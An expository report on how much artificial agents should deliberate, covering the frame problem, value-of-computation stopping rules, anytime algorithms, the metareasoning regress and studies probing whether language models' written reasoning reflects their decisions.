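# How much artificial agents should deliberate: the cost of thinking and the risk of rigid behaviour

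## What it means for an agent to deliberate, and what deliberation costs

An artificial agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Delivery robots and chess programs are examples. Some agents deliberate, meaning they compare several possible actions before picking one, while others go straight from the situation to a response. Deliberating takes time, energy and hardware. An agent that skips it saves these resources, but may carry on with its usual response after the situation has changed and another action would serve its goal better. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied this trade-off since at least the 1950s, when the economist Herbert Simon argued that theories of rational choice should take limits on thinking into account.

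### Dennett's three robots

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1984) showed both sides of the trade-off with a story about robots. The robot R1 needs its spare battery, which sits on a wagon in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the key, plans to pull the wagon out of the room, and does so straight away. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has the bomb's position stored, but its program doesn't infer that pulling the wagon out will also bring the bomb.

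The designers respond with R1D1, a robot that deduces the consequences of a planned act before it acts. R1D1 proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, but the bomb goes off after it starts a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. So the designers add a method for tagging consequences as relevant or irrelevant. The new robot, R2D1, sits outside the door listing thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

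Unlike R1, which thinks too little, its successors fail because they think too much. According to Dennett, better knowledge would not solve R1D1's problem. Even if R1D1 had the correct probability of every effect of every action, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the wagon when the wagon moves, it would still have to find that one fact among all the others before the deadline. Tagging consequences doesn't help R2D1 either, because it has to spend time deriving each one before it can tag it. Dennett requires a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and selects the part it uses without going through the rest.

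Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem, a term the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined for a narrower puzzle about representing the effects of actions. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the problem is how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate once the robot has begun a course of action.

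The robots are fictional, and R1D1 is a caricature of the early planning programs that worked by logical deduction. Exhaustive checking has sometimes worked. An early version of Shakey, a robot at the research institute SRI, operated in surroundings so bare that its program could check every feature that might change. R1D1 fails because it has too many things to check in the time available.

### Deliberation and reaction

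To say that a machine thinks too much or too little, we need a definition of thinking that applies to machines. Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, divides deliberation into three operations. The agent first proposes candidate actions or plans based on its current state. It then promotes some candidates and demotes others by some criterion, in many systems by scoring each one. Finally, it acts on the result, usually by carrying out the candidate with the highest score. A reaction is the limiting case in which the agent proposes exactly one candidate, so there is nothing to weigh, and proposing and acting become a single operation.

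This definition doesn't require language, consciousness or even a brain. Sourbut counts climbing plants as weak deliberators, since they send out shoots in several directions and put their growth into the ones that find support and light. The definition also doesn't imply that deliberating is better than reacting. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, computes one adjustment at each step and applies it, so each step is a reaction. Natural selection tries out enormous numbers of variants and, on Sourbut's account, uses far more resources to do about as well. A good enough proposal can make up for having no alternatives, and gradient descent starts from a much better proposal than natural selection does.

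Although Dennett's robot R1 makes a plan, it only reacts, because it comes up with a single course of action and takes it. R1D1 also comes up with a single action, but it checks that action before taking it, so it compares "pull the wagon" with "leave it alone". Sourbut likewise counts two proposals in a parliamentary vote on a single motion. An agent can therefore use unlimited computation on just two options. The number of options an agent compares is separate from how closely it examines each one, and increasing either takes more computation.

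A thermostat keeps a room warm without deliberating. Each time the temperature drops below a set level, it reacts by turning the heating on, and it never computes what else it might do.

A chess program that searches is an equally clear case of an agent that does deliberate, because all of Sourbut's operations are identifiable parts of the program. Leela Chess Zero, described in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), combines a search procedure with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers come from training. The network gives each legal move a probability, which the search uses as a first guide to which moves to explore. The network also predicts the result of the game from each position the search reaches. The search visits moves more often if they have a higher initial probability or a better predicted result, and the engine plays the move with the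 most visits.

Without the search, the network receives a board position and returns a probability for every legal move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines a version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, the adjustable numbers just mentioned. Playing the network's top move already makes for strong chess. Read literally, Sourbut's scheme counts a list of weighted moves as a set of weighted proposals, and he accepts such systems as deliberators in a very basic sense. But the rules of chess supply the list, and the program has no step that plays a move out to see what follows. It seems more useful to call this a reaction, unless something inside the network turns out to compare the moves.

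*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tested whether a chess network looks ahead, using a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal numbers, or activations. On chess puzzles, the probe identified the best move two turns into the future with 92% accuracy. Activations on the square where that later move would land also had an unusually large influence on the network's output. This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, representing a future move without any visible intermediate step. It is weaker evidence of deliberation, because representing the winning line does not show that the network also represented a losing line and rejected it.

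### Language models and their visible reasoning

Language models, the hardest case, are neural networks that work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, the network computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers set the network's parameters during training. Inference means running the trained network to produce output, and it takes computation every time.

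A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before answering. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write such a chain, typically by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Each extra token requires another run of the network, so a longer chain takes more computation. The thinking budget is the number of reasoning tokens the model may use or chooses to use.

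A chain of thought can be deliberation, as when a model writes down two approaches, finds a flaw in one and follows the other. But the text can have the same form even if the model had already made its choice before writing it.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied when two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call a tool, an outside function such as a search engine. A probe on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with a score above 0.90 in all four pairings of model and test set, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

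Predicting the decision from the early signal doesn't show whether the signal affects it, so the researchers also altered the signal. They took the average activation before tool calls, subtracted the average before decisions not to call a tool, and added multiples of the difference to the model's activations as it ran. At the strongest setting, this reversed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the test set and whether the change was toward or away from a tool call. A comparable change derived from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

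In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B writes in its reasoning chain that it has no way to play music, and it tells the user so. Under steering, it writes about the same mismatch in its chain, but then writes that the correct action is to set the volume to 100. In one set of tests, steering towards a tool call reversed 62% of Qwen's decisions with reasoning switched on and 29% with it off. If the chain were an independent check on the choice, one would expect fewer reversals with reasoning on.

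Still, predicting a decision early doesn't show that the model has already made it, because the decision may be predictable from the question alone. *Why2Speak* (2026) controls for this in a model that reasons about whether to intervene. A probe on activations before the reasoning scored 0.664, and a baseline that saw only the input text scored 0.631, a gap well within the margins of error. In that model, the decision seems to form during the chain of reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds similar evidence with a cruder method, cutting the chain off and requiring an immediate answer. Accuracy was 0.14 after the second step, 0.27 after the third and 0.56 with the complete chain, so the later steps improved the answers.

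Much of this disagreement may come down to how hard the task is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. It compared how well the final answer could be predicted by a probe on the model's activations and by a second language model reading the chain so far. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe could identify the answer long before the second model could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of the two methods rose more or less together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern less clearly, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227. So a model's written reasoning can matter on one question and be mostly for show on another,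 even though the style is much the same.

Visible reasoning, then, is neither sufficient nor necessary for deliberation. Leela's search compares thousands of positions without writing a sentence. It is less clear whether language models also compare options without writing them out. In *What's the Plan?*, altering activations at the end of one line of verse changed both the rhyme word of the next line and the words leading up to it, across many models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could also read the coming rhyme from the activations of three model families, but when they swapped activations between runs, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on that information. Even a model that prepares a rhyme in advance may not have compared it with alternatives.

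What the length of a chain does reliably indicate is how much computation the model has spent.

### The components of deliberation cost

The philosopher Thomas Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, puts the trade-off into one line:

V(π) = U(π) − C(π)

Here π is the program that the agent runs, U(π) is how well the program does at its task, and C(π) is what running it costs. The cost is at bottom an opportunity cost. Memory or energy that goes into one decision is not available for another, and its price is whatever good it would have done there. Nobody can list all those other uses, so in practice researchers count something measurable, such as steps of computation, and assume that the true cost is proportional to it. Writing C̃(π) for the measured quantity, the formula becomes

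V(π) = U(π) − C̃(π)/β

where β is the amount of the resource that is worth one unit of performance. To take invented numbers, let β be 10,000 tokens. A program that scores 5 and uses 20,000 tokens is worth 3. One that scores 4 and uses 2,000 tokens is worth 3.8, and is the better program to run.

Deliberation takes computation, money, energy and time, and it helps to distinguish them. Computation is the amount of work done, such as positions searched, tokens written or memory occupied. The same computation can require more money and energy on one machine than on another. Spreading a chess engine's search over a hundred processors takes at least as much computation and power, but the engine chooses its move sooner. A chain of thought is harder to speed up this way because each token depends on the ones before it.

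Delay matters because the world does not wait. In the section *Computational Limits* of their textbook on artificial intelligence, David Poole and Alan Mackworth remark that there is little use in spending ten minutes to find out what the best action was ten minutes ago. They illustrate the point with an anytime algorithm, a procedure that always has a current best answer ready and improves it with more time. In their example the answer keeps getting better, while the penalty for waiting grows steadily. The net value peaks at about 2.5 time units, which is when the agent should stop and act. After 4.3 units the agent would have done better to act on its initial guess. (The expected gain from one more step, minus the cost of that step, is the value of computation.)

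Poole and Mackworth point out that the steady penalty is a simplification. Real penalties usually depend on deadlines, and the agent may not know when those fall. For R1D1, waiting did almost no harm until the bomb exploded, when the loss was total. A fixed penalty per unit is a fair approximation for tokens and electricity, but it can be badly wrong for delay.

### Heuristics, cached policies and rigidity

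An agent can deliberate less by using a heuristic, a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information or skips some of the computation. A chess player who always captures the most valuable piece on offer is using one. An agent can also use a cached policy, a stored mapping from situations to actions that it learned earlier or that a designer wrote for it. The agent follows this mapping without comparing the options when it acts. Leela's network without the search is an example, since it was trained to match its move probabilities to the visit counts of earlier searches, where the deliberation took place.

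Both kinds of shortcut rely on the present situation resembling the ones they suit. Dennett observed that programs built on stored stereotypes do well when events fit those stereotypes, but otherwise behave like insects following instincts that no longer suit their situation. This report calls that failure rigidity. An agent is rigid if it does not change its behaviour when a change in the situation, one it could have detected, makes another action better by its own goals. A thermostat that heats a room with the window open wastes fuel, but it is not rigid in this sense if it cannot detect that the window is open. It would be rigid if it had a window sensor but still followed the same rule.

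## How much one more step of thinking is worth

An agent that can deliberate has to keep choosing between computing more and acting on what it has. One approach is to compute more only when the expected improvement in the action is worth more than the time and other resources the computation would use.

This idea comes from work on the value of information. According to the history in *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), the decision analyst Ronald Howard published a theory in 1966 of what it is worth to learn an uncertain fact, and James Matheson applied the same reasoning to computation in 1968. The statistician I. J. Good independently proposed the idea that same year as a way to control search in chess programs. He later coined the term "type II rationality", which *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) traces to a 1971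 paper and explains as maximising expected utility with the cost of deliberation included. Classical, or "type I", rationality ignores that cost. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Eric Horvitz brought the idea to medical software. His paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) separated the benefit of better information to a decision from the harm of delaying it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing* (1991) then set out a general procedure for controlling a program's search.

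### The formula and the stopping rule

Let α be the action that the agent would take if it stopped thinking now, and α_S the action it would take after a further computation S. In Russell and Wefald's theory, as Schut and Wooldridge present it, the value of the computation is

VOC(S) = E[U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(|S|)

Here U is the utility of an action, and E is the average over the possible results of the computation S. |S| is how long S takes, and TC is the cost of a delay that long. The agent repeatedly runs the computation with the highest value, recalculating the values each time, and acts once no computation has a positive value.

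Suppose action A is worth 10, while B is worth either 14 or 2 with equal chance. B is worth 8 on average, so an agent that acts now takes A and gets 10. If it first runs a computation that reveals what B is worth, it will take B half the time and get 14, and otherwise stay with A and get 10. Its expected result rises from 10 to 12, so the computation is worth running if it uses resources worth less than 2.

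All of this gain comes from cases where the agent changes its choice. If B were worth 9 or 7, its average would still be 8, but finding out which would be worth nothing, because A is the better choice either way. The gain also shrinks as A's value moves away from B's average. It is 3 when A is worth 8, and zero when A is worth at least 14 or at most 2. If the computation costs 1, the agent should run it only when A is worth between 4 and 12. Hay and colleagues prove more generally that when one option has a known value, the values for which thinking is worthwhile form a single range, which includes the expected value of the best alternative.

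Computations can also give wrong answers. In *How Much Thought* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, jimrandomh calculates the benefit of thinking as the loss from a wrong decision times the net chance of correcting it, which is the probability that thinking turns a wrong choice into a right one minus the probability that it does the reverse. Suppose the computation gives B's worth correctly only 80% of the time. In 40% of cases the agent rightly switches to B and gains 4, but in 10% it switches to a B worth 2 and loses 8. The expected gain drops from 2 to 0.8. The two possible mistakes lose different amounts here, so a single figure for the loss from a wrong decision is too simple. If the computation is right only two times in three, the gains and losses cancel, and it is worth nothing to the agent.

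### Thinking as a decision process

The formula above assumes that the agent acts straight after S. But deliberation usually takes many steps, and part of the value of one step is that it opens the way to others. Hay and colleagues handle this by describing thinking itself as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choosing a sequence of actions when chance affects what each action leads to. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. In a metalevel Markov decision process the actions are computations, so they change what the agent believes and leave the outside world alone. It has four parts:

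- A state is the list of results that the agent's computations have produced so far. These results determine how good each real action looks. The list is empty at the start.
- In each state the agent can run one of the available computations or make a special move, written ⊥, that ends deliberation.
- Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible result of a computation, given the results so far.
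- The reward for each computation is −c, where c is its cost. The reward for stopping is the expected utility of the action that looks best at that point.

A policy for this process specifies what to do in every state: which computation to run, or whether to stop. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) treats such policies as mathematical descriptions of decision strategies that a person could use. The value of a policy is

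V = E[−cN + max μ_i]

where N is the number of computations it runs and μ_i is the expected utility of action i when it stops. This is Icard's performance minus cost, applied to a program that chooses its own computations. The value of a computation is now what the agent can expect if it runs that computation and continues in the best possible way, minus what it would get by stopping at once. The stopping rule stays the same.

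The transition probabilities require the agent to predict the results of its own computations. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, each computation simulates an action once, and the simulation either succeeds or fails. The agent starts out treating every success rate as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, it estimates the rate as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is also the probability that the next simulation succeeds. With three successes and one failure, the estimate is 4/6. One more success would raise it to 5/7, and a failure would lower it to 4/7. So before running the next simulation, the agent can work out how far its estimate might move and how likely each change is.

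Hay and colleagues also prove that, on average, the best policy runs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c. (The value of perfect information is the expected gain from learning everything relevant at once, without any computation.) In a particular case, though, the best policy can use more computation than the decision is worth. Suppose one option is known to succeed half the time, and the other succeeds either one time in three or two times in three. Each simulated success of the uncertain option cancels a simulated failure, so after equal numbers of both, the agent's beliefs are back where they started. If a simulation was worthwhile at the beginning, another is worthwhile now, however many the agent has already run. Longer runs of ties are less likely, and the agent is certain to stop eventually.

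### Where looking one step ahead fails

Working out the exact value of a computation means considering every sequence of computations that might follow, which is usually far too much work. Russell and Wefald's shortcut, called the myopic or meta-greedy rule, was to evaluate each computation as if it were the last one before acting.

Looking only one step ahead can fail when two computations are useful only together. Suppose A is again worth 10, and B is worth 6 + X + Y, where X and Y are independent and each is equally likely to be +3 or −3. If the agent learns only X, its estimate of B becomes 9 or 3, so it still takes A. The same is true if it learns only Y. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore finds no benefit in either computation and takes A immediately. But there is a one in four chance that X and Y are both +3, which makes B worth 12. Learning both therefore raises the expected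 result from 10 to 10.5.

Now suppose each computation reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. An agent that plans further ahead learns X first and stops computing if X is −3, because B is then worth at most 6. It learns Y only if X is +3. It does 1.5 computations on average, which reduces its payoff by 0.3 and leaves a net gain of 0.2.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes a more lifelike case. An emergency manager must use slow weather simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Evacuating a city costs 1 and failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits costs 20, so evacuating is better if the chance of serious damage is above 5%. The manager starts with an estimate of 10%. With the paper's numbers, one simulation in which the city escapes lowers the estimate to exactly 5%, which is not low enough to change the plan. A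 second lowers it to 3.3%, and the manager can call off the evacuation. A manager who looks only one simulation ahead therefore has no reason to run any.

An agent that follows the one-step rule may stop thinking too soon, but it never thinks for too long. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the rule calls for more thinking, the best policy does too. When the rule calls for stopping, it is guaranteed to be right only if it would also call for stopping in every state that further thinking could lead to. That condition fails in the example with X and Y, because once the agent knows that X is +3, learning Y is worth 1 before subtracting the cost of thinking.

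Hay and colleagues' remedy is a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of computations as long as they all concern the same action. It solves the example because X and Y both concern B. It can still miss cases where the agent would change its choice only after learning about two different actions. In a test with 25 actions, the blinkered policy did better than all the other methods they tried. Lowering the penalty on computation soon stopped helping the one-step rule, because the rule reached a point where no single simulation could change the choice.

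Even so, the one-step rule can work well. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald call the assumption behind the rule "untenable in general", yet they used it in a program that plays the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play which cannot affect the choice of move, and it examined significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way.

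Later work on Go also showed a benefit from choosing when to stop. Hay and colleagues modified a Go program called Pachi to estimate how much another simulated game could improve its next move. When the estimate fell below a threshold, the program moved and saved its unused simulations for later turns. On a small board, with a budget of 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of games against Pachi's version of UCT, a common search method. This opponent was not Pachi's strongest version, and the researchers had tuned the threshold in advance. The advantage was greatest with medium budgets. Stopping early led to bad moves when the budget was small, and the saved simulations added little when it was large.

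### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

An agent can run one procedure and decide only when to stop it, instead of evaluating each computation. This is easiest with an anytime algorithm, which has an answer ready whenever it is interrupted. Poole and Mackworth's example uses one. Dean and Boddy (1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. They also required that the algorithm can pause and resume with almost no overhead, and that its answers improve predictably.

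Dean and Boddy imagine a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. The objects come out from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right. A program that spent the same time on every image would leave time unused when few objects arrived and miss some when many did.

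To decide how long to run an anytime algorithm, an agent needs the algorithm's performance profile, which the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein defines as the expected quality of its output as a function of running time. Designers can estimate a profile by running the algorithm on many problems and recording how its answers improve. Schut and Wooldridge describe how Boddy and Dean did this for a robot courier that must choose the order of its deliveries and plan a path between stops. The robot uses an anytime algorithm for each task, and the two profiles determine how it divides its time between them.

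The one-step rule gives the right answer when the profile has diminishing returns, meaning each extra second improves the answer by less than the one before. If the next second isn't worthwhile, no later second will be. Other algorithms produce nothing useful until they finish, so the rule would stop them before they started. Learning about X and Y is like this, because the whole benefit comes with the last computation.

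Diminishing returns also make it simple to divide a processor's time among several problems. Dean and Boddy's method gives each slice of time to the problem whose answer would improve fastest, leaving out any problem whose deadline has passed.

### The best time to stop

With a formula for the profile, we can calculate the best stopping time. Suppose the quality of the answer after t seconds is V(1 − e^(−t/τ)). V is the quality of a perfect answer, and τ measures how slow the machine is: every τ seconds, the answer closes about 63% of its remaining distance from perfect. If delay costs c per second, the net value of stopping at time t is

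N(t) = V(1 − e^(−t/τ)) − ct

Quality improves at a rate of (V/τ)e^(−t/τ), which falls as time passes. The agent should stop when this rate has dropped to c, the cost of waiting. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives

t* = τ ln(V/(cτ))

If V/τ is no greater than c, even the first moment of thinking isn't worth the wait, and the agent should act immediately.

The table compares two machines when V = 100 and c = 5. The one with τ = 1 is twice as fast as the one with τ = 2.

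| | τ = 2 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best stopping time | 4.6 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Quality of the answer | 90 | 95 |
| Cost of delay | 23 | 15 |
| Net value | 67 | 80 |

The faster machine should stop 1.6 seconds sooner, but because it runs twice as fast, it still does about 30% more computation than the slower one. Faster hardware therefore gives the agent a reason to think more, even though it also shortens the delay.

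A faster machine should sometimes think for longer, though. With the same V and c, a slow machine with τ = 15 should stop after 4.3 seconds, with an answer of quality 25. A machine twice as fast should continue for 7.4 seconds and reach 62.5, because it improves its answer fast enough to justify the longer wait. The formula also leaves out energy. If we subtract k for the energy used in each τ seconds of computation, cτ becomes cτ + k, and the best amount of computation no longer grows without limit as machines get faster.

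Greater urgency can change which method an agent should use and how long to run it. Horvitz describes an intensive-care system that has to decide whether to give a patient an expensive treatment, based on the estimated probability that the patient has a certain condition. The system can estimate this by random sampling, which starts slowly but eventually becomes more precise, or by starting with a simplified medical model, which gives a rough answer sooner. Sampling is better at first, but the quicker method becomes better if the patient's oxygen falls to a critical level. Under severe time pressure, a stored default can be better than any computed answer.

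Horvitz illustrates this with sketched curves, but the formula above produces the same effect. Suppose the slow method has V = 100 and τ = 2, and the quick one has V = 70 and τ = 0.5. If each second of delay reduces the value by 5, the slow method is worth 67 and the quick one 59, each at its best stopping time. If each second reduces it by 20, the slow method is worth 23 and the quick one 41.

### Learning which computations to run

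Few real problems have such a neat formula. Callaway and colleagues showed that an agent can instead learn a good approximation to the value of computation through practice. If more computation never makes decisions worse on average, the benefit of a computation, before costs, is at least the benefit of running it and then acting at once, and at most the benefit of perfect information. Both bounds are easier to calculate than the benefit itself. Their method estimates the benefit as a weighted mixture of the two bounds and a third quantity, the benefit of perfect information about only the facts relevant to that computation. It then subtracts a weighted cost, and finds the best weights by trying different values over thousands of practice problems.

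In the example with X and Y, the lower quantity is 0 and the upper quantity is 0.5. An estimate that gives some weight to the upper quantity can therefore be positive, in which case the agent continues past the first step, where the one-step rule stops.

Callaway and colleagues tested the method on a problem where the agent could simulate between two and five actions before choosing one. The learned policy scored 0.654 after subtracting the cost of computation, which was 99.1% of the best possible score. The blinkered policy scored slightly higher, at 0.656, while the one-step rule scored 0.60 and a policy of always thinking as long as possible scored 0.20. But on problems that required planning several moves ahead, the learned policy scored 0.392, compared with 0.368 for an adapted version of the blinkered policy. The learned policy reached 98.4% of the best possible score on small planning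 problems. Callaway and colleagues did not make this comparison on larger ones because computing the best policy would have taken more than six hours.

These scores don't include the time it takes to choose each computation. The researchers did count it in the tornado problem, where each choice took a few milliseconds and each weather simulation at least 15 minutes. The learned policy led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities, which is a fairly weak alternative. When the computations are quick, choosing between them can take more time than it saves. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studies how to divide limited resources between choosing computations and running them. Developers can also train a language model to adjust how long it reasons.

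### Predicting how useful thinking will be

With all these methods, an agent can estimate how useful more thinking will be without knowing what it will conclude. It only needs to know which results are possible and how likely they are. In the first example, the agent knows only that B is equally likely to be worth 14 or 2, and this is enough to show that finding out is worth 2.

An agent can get these probabilities from records of its earlier computations, just as designers get performance profiles. The records don't have to be complete. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989), Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman use partial knowledge of how a method performs to control how much effort a medical program puts into a problem. The program can refine this knowledge with experience, including by analysing its past problem-solving when idle. Hay and colleagues rely on even less in their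 Go program. They calculate an upper limit on the value of further simulations that holds for any distribution of results within a fixed range. If the simulations wouldn't be worth the computation even at this limit, the program can safely stop.

This answer is weaker when the situation changes, because the records describe the old situation. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an exact model of the agent's own computations, including how likely each result is. Suppose B used to be worth 9 or 7, and the agent learned from experience that checking B never changes its choice. Then B's worth changes to 14 or 2. Checking would now be worth 2, but the value in the agent's records is still zero. Following the stopping rule exactly makes the agent rigid, because it doesn't check B and so never gets the result that would correct its records.

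## The regress of deciding how to decide

An agent that follows the stopping rule has to estimate what each computation is worth, and the estimate itself takes computation. Suppose checking an option improves the expected result by 2 and uses resources worth 1. If making the estimate uses another 0.5, the agent still comes out ahead by 0.5. If it uses another 1.5, the agent would have done better to act at once. To know beforehand whether the estimate is worth making, the agent needs another estimate, which also uses resources.

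Philosophers and economists call this the regress problem. The argument has four premises:

1. Before a rational agent deliberates, it weighs whether deliberating is worth the cost.
2. This weighing is itself deliberation, so the agent must first weigh whether to do it.
3. Every round of weighing raises a new question of the same kind, so the series never ends.
4. An act is rational only if the agent has settled every question in the series.

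It follows that no agent with limited time ever acts rationally. Making each round shorter than the one before doesn't help. If the rounds take 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 units of time, and so on, the total never exceeds 1, but the agent would still have to begin with the highest round, which doesn't exist.

Each of the main replies rejects a different premise. Some researchers judge the agent's design and drop premise 1's requirement that the agent do the weighing itself. Others reject premise 2, because an agent can decide when to think by applying a fixed rule that takes little computation and no deliberation. The economist Barton Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues, against premise 3, that the series does reach an end. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, rejects premise 4.

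### Lipman's fixed point

The regress can make economists' theories inconsistent. Economists can explain imperfect choices by assuming that finding the best action takes too much effort. But if they then assume that people pick the best decision procedure, they need to explain why people are better at choosing procedures than at choosing actions.

Lipman imagines an agent that gets $100 for one action and f(1) dollars for another. The agent knows that f(1) is 0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 if it is not, but it doesn't know whether the number is prime. Lipman therefore treats both values of f(1) as possible from the agent's point of view, even though one of them is logically impossible, and treats computation as ruling out impossible cases.

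The agent can now also work out f(1) before it chooses. If it considers the two answers equally likely, this raises its expected payoff from $100 to $150, before subtracting the cost of the work. But each new option brings new uncertainty, and with it new options for resolving that uncertainty. The agent may not know whether its calculator can handle the number, so it has a reason to look for a better algorithm, and then it may not know which book of algorithms to buy.

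Let F(O) be the enlarged set of options that the agent has once we include every way of resolving its uncertainty about the options in O. If A is the set of actions, the regress is the series A, F(A), F(F(A)) and so on. Lipman proves that there is a fixed point, a set O* for which

O* = F(O*)

The series always reaches O* if we continue it past all the finite steps (1, 2, 3 and so on), as mathematicians do in set theory. The finite steps alone aren't always enough. In O*, every way of thinking further about the options is already one of the options, so the agent has no further options to consider and takes the one that looks best to it.

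Lipman uses this series to find the right description of the agent's choice, and the agent doesn't have to go through it. "Best" here means best as the agent perceives it, and Lipman allows that its perceptions may be totally inaccurate. So the proof shows that a theory in which thinking takes effort can be consistent, but it doesn't help an agent decide how long to think. Thorstad adds that the higher problems in the series look less and less like anything a limited agent faces, because the effort needed to solve them grows quickly and they soon bring little extra benefit. He also cites a result by the economist Philippe Mongin, who found a solution to the regress only for agents whose deliberation ignores the evidence and leads to the same action in every state of the world.

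### How hard it is to allocate thinking

Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, a survey of economic work on limited thinking, also stressed the regress. The blog post *Cognitive Economics* argues that, in practice, working out how much time to spend on a decision is almost always strictly harder than the decision itself. That seems too strong if a rough answer will do. In the tornado problem, choosing a simulation took far less time than running it. The claim is closer to the truth for an agent that wants the exact optimum.

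*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, classifies three metareasoning problems by difficulty, using standard classes. Metareasoning means deciding which computations to perform and when to stop. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and finding one is as hard as in any other problem with quick checks. No known method solves every large case of such a problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as an NP-complete one.

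One problem they study is how to divide computing time among several tasks. A newspaper company has from midnight to 5 a.m. to improve its delivery truck routes in three cities, and it knows how much it will save in each city after any amount of computing. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all six on the third. The extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't build the best plan one hour at a time.

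Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete. It becomes easy if every task has diminishing returns throughout, but they point out that many algorithms produce no improvement during an initial set-up phase. Their proof doesn't rule out methods that are fast when there are few units of time to divide, as in the newspaper example.

An agent must also decide which action to evaluate first. Suppose a robot can dig at one of three sites. The first has gold, worth 5, with probability 1/8. The second has silver, worth 3, with probability 1/2, and the third has copper, worth 2, also with probability 1/2. Finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. The robot has five units of time. Testing for silver takes three, and testing for gold or copper takes two. The best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot should test for gold next, because copper could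 no longer change its choice, while a positive gold test would raise the expected value of the gold site to 3.33, just above silver. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. Choosing the first test is NP-hard in general, even if each action allows only one test with two possible results and every final value is −1, 0 or 1.

In the last problem, the agent chooses questions to find out what situation it is in. A robot faces a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it acts only if it is certain. If it can ask one question, it should ask whether it is inside a building, because a yes means the gap is a staircase. If it can ask two, it should start by dropping something and listening for the impact, even though that result alone can't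 settle what the gap is. This plan has an expected value of 5/12, while any plan that starts with another question has an expected value of at most 1/3.

This problem is NP-hard even when each situation allows only one answer to each question. The general case is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Researchers believe this makes it harder than the single-answer case.

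These results concern the worst cases, and Conitzer and Sandholm say they are not arguing against metareasoning. An agent that insists on the optimal allocation may use more time working out how to allocate its thinking than that allocation could save. It can instead use a method that is usually fast or only nearly optimal, but someone still has to choose that method. Conitzer and Sandholm's suggestions for future research include "meta-metareasoning" algorithms to control the metareasoning, which is the next step of the regress.

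### Stopping at a fixed rule

A fixed rule such as "search for two seconds, then move" avoids these calculations. An agent applying the rule reacts without comparing alternatives, so the question of whether to deliberate about deliberating doesn't arise. Icard notes that a designer can build the answer to "think or act?" into the agent. He also points out that once an agent has begun to deliberate, it has already ruled out any program that starts differently, so it may conclude too late that it should have acted at once.

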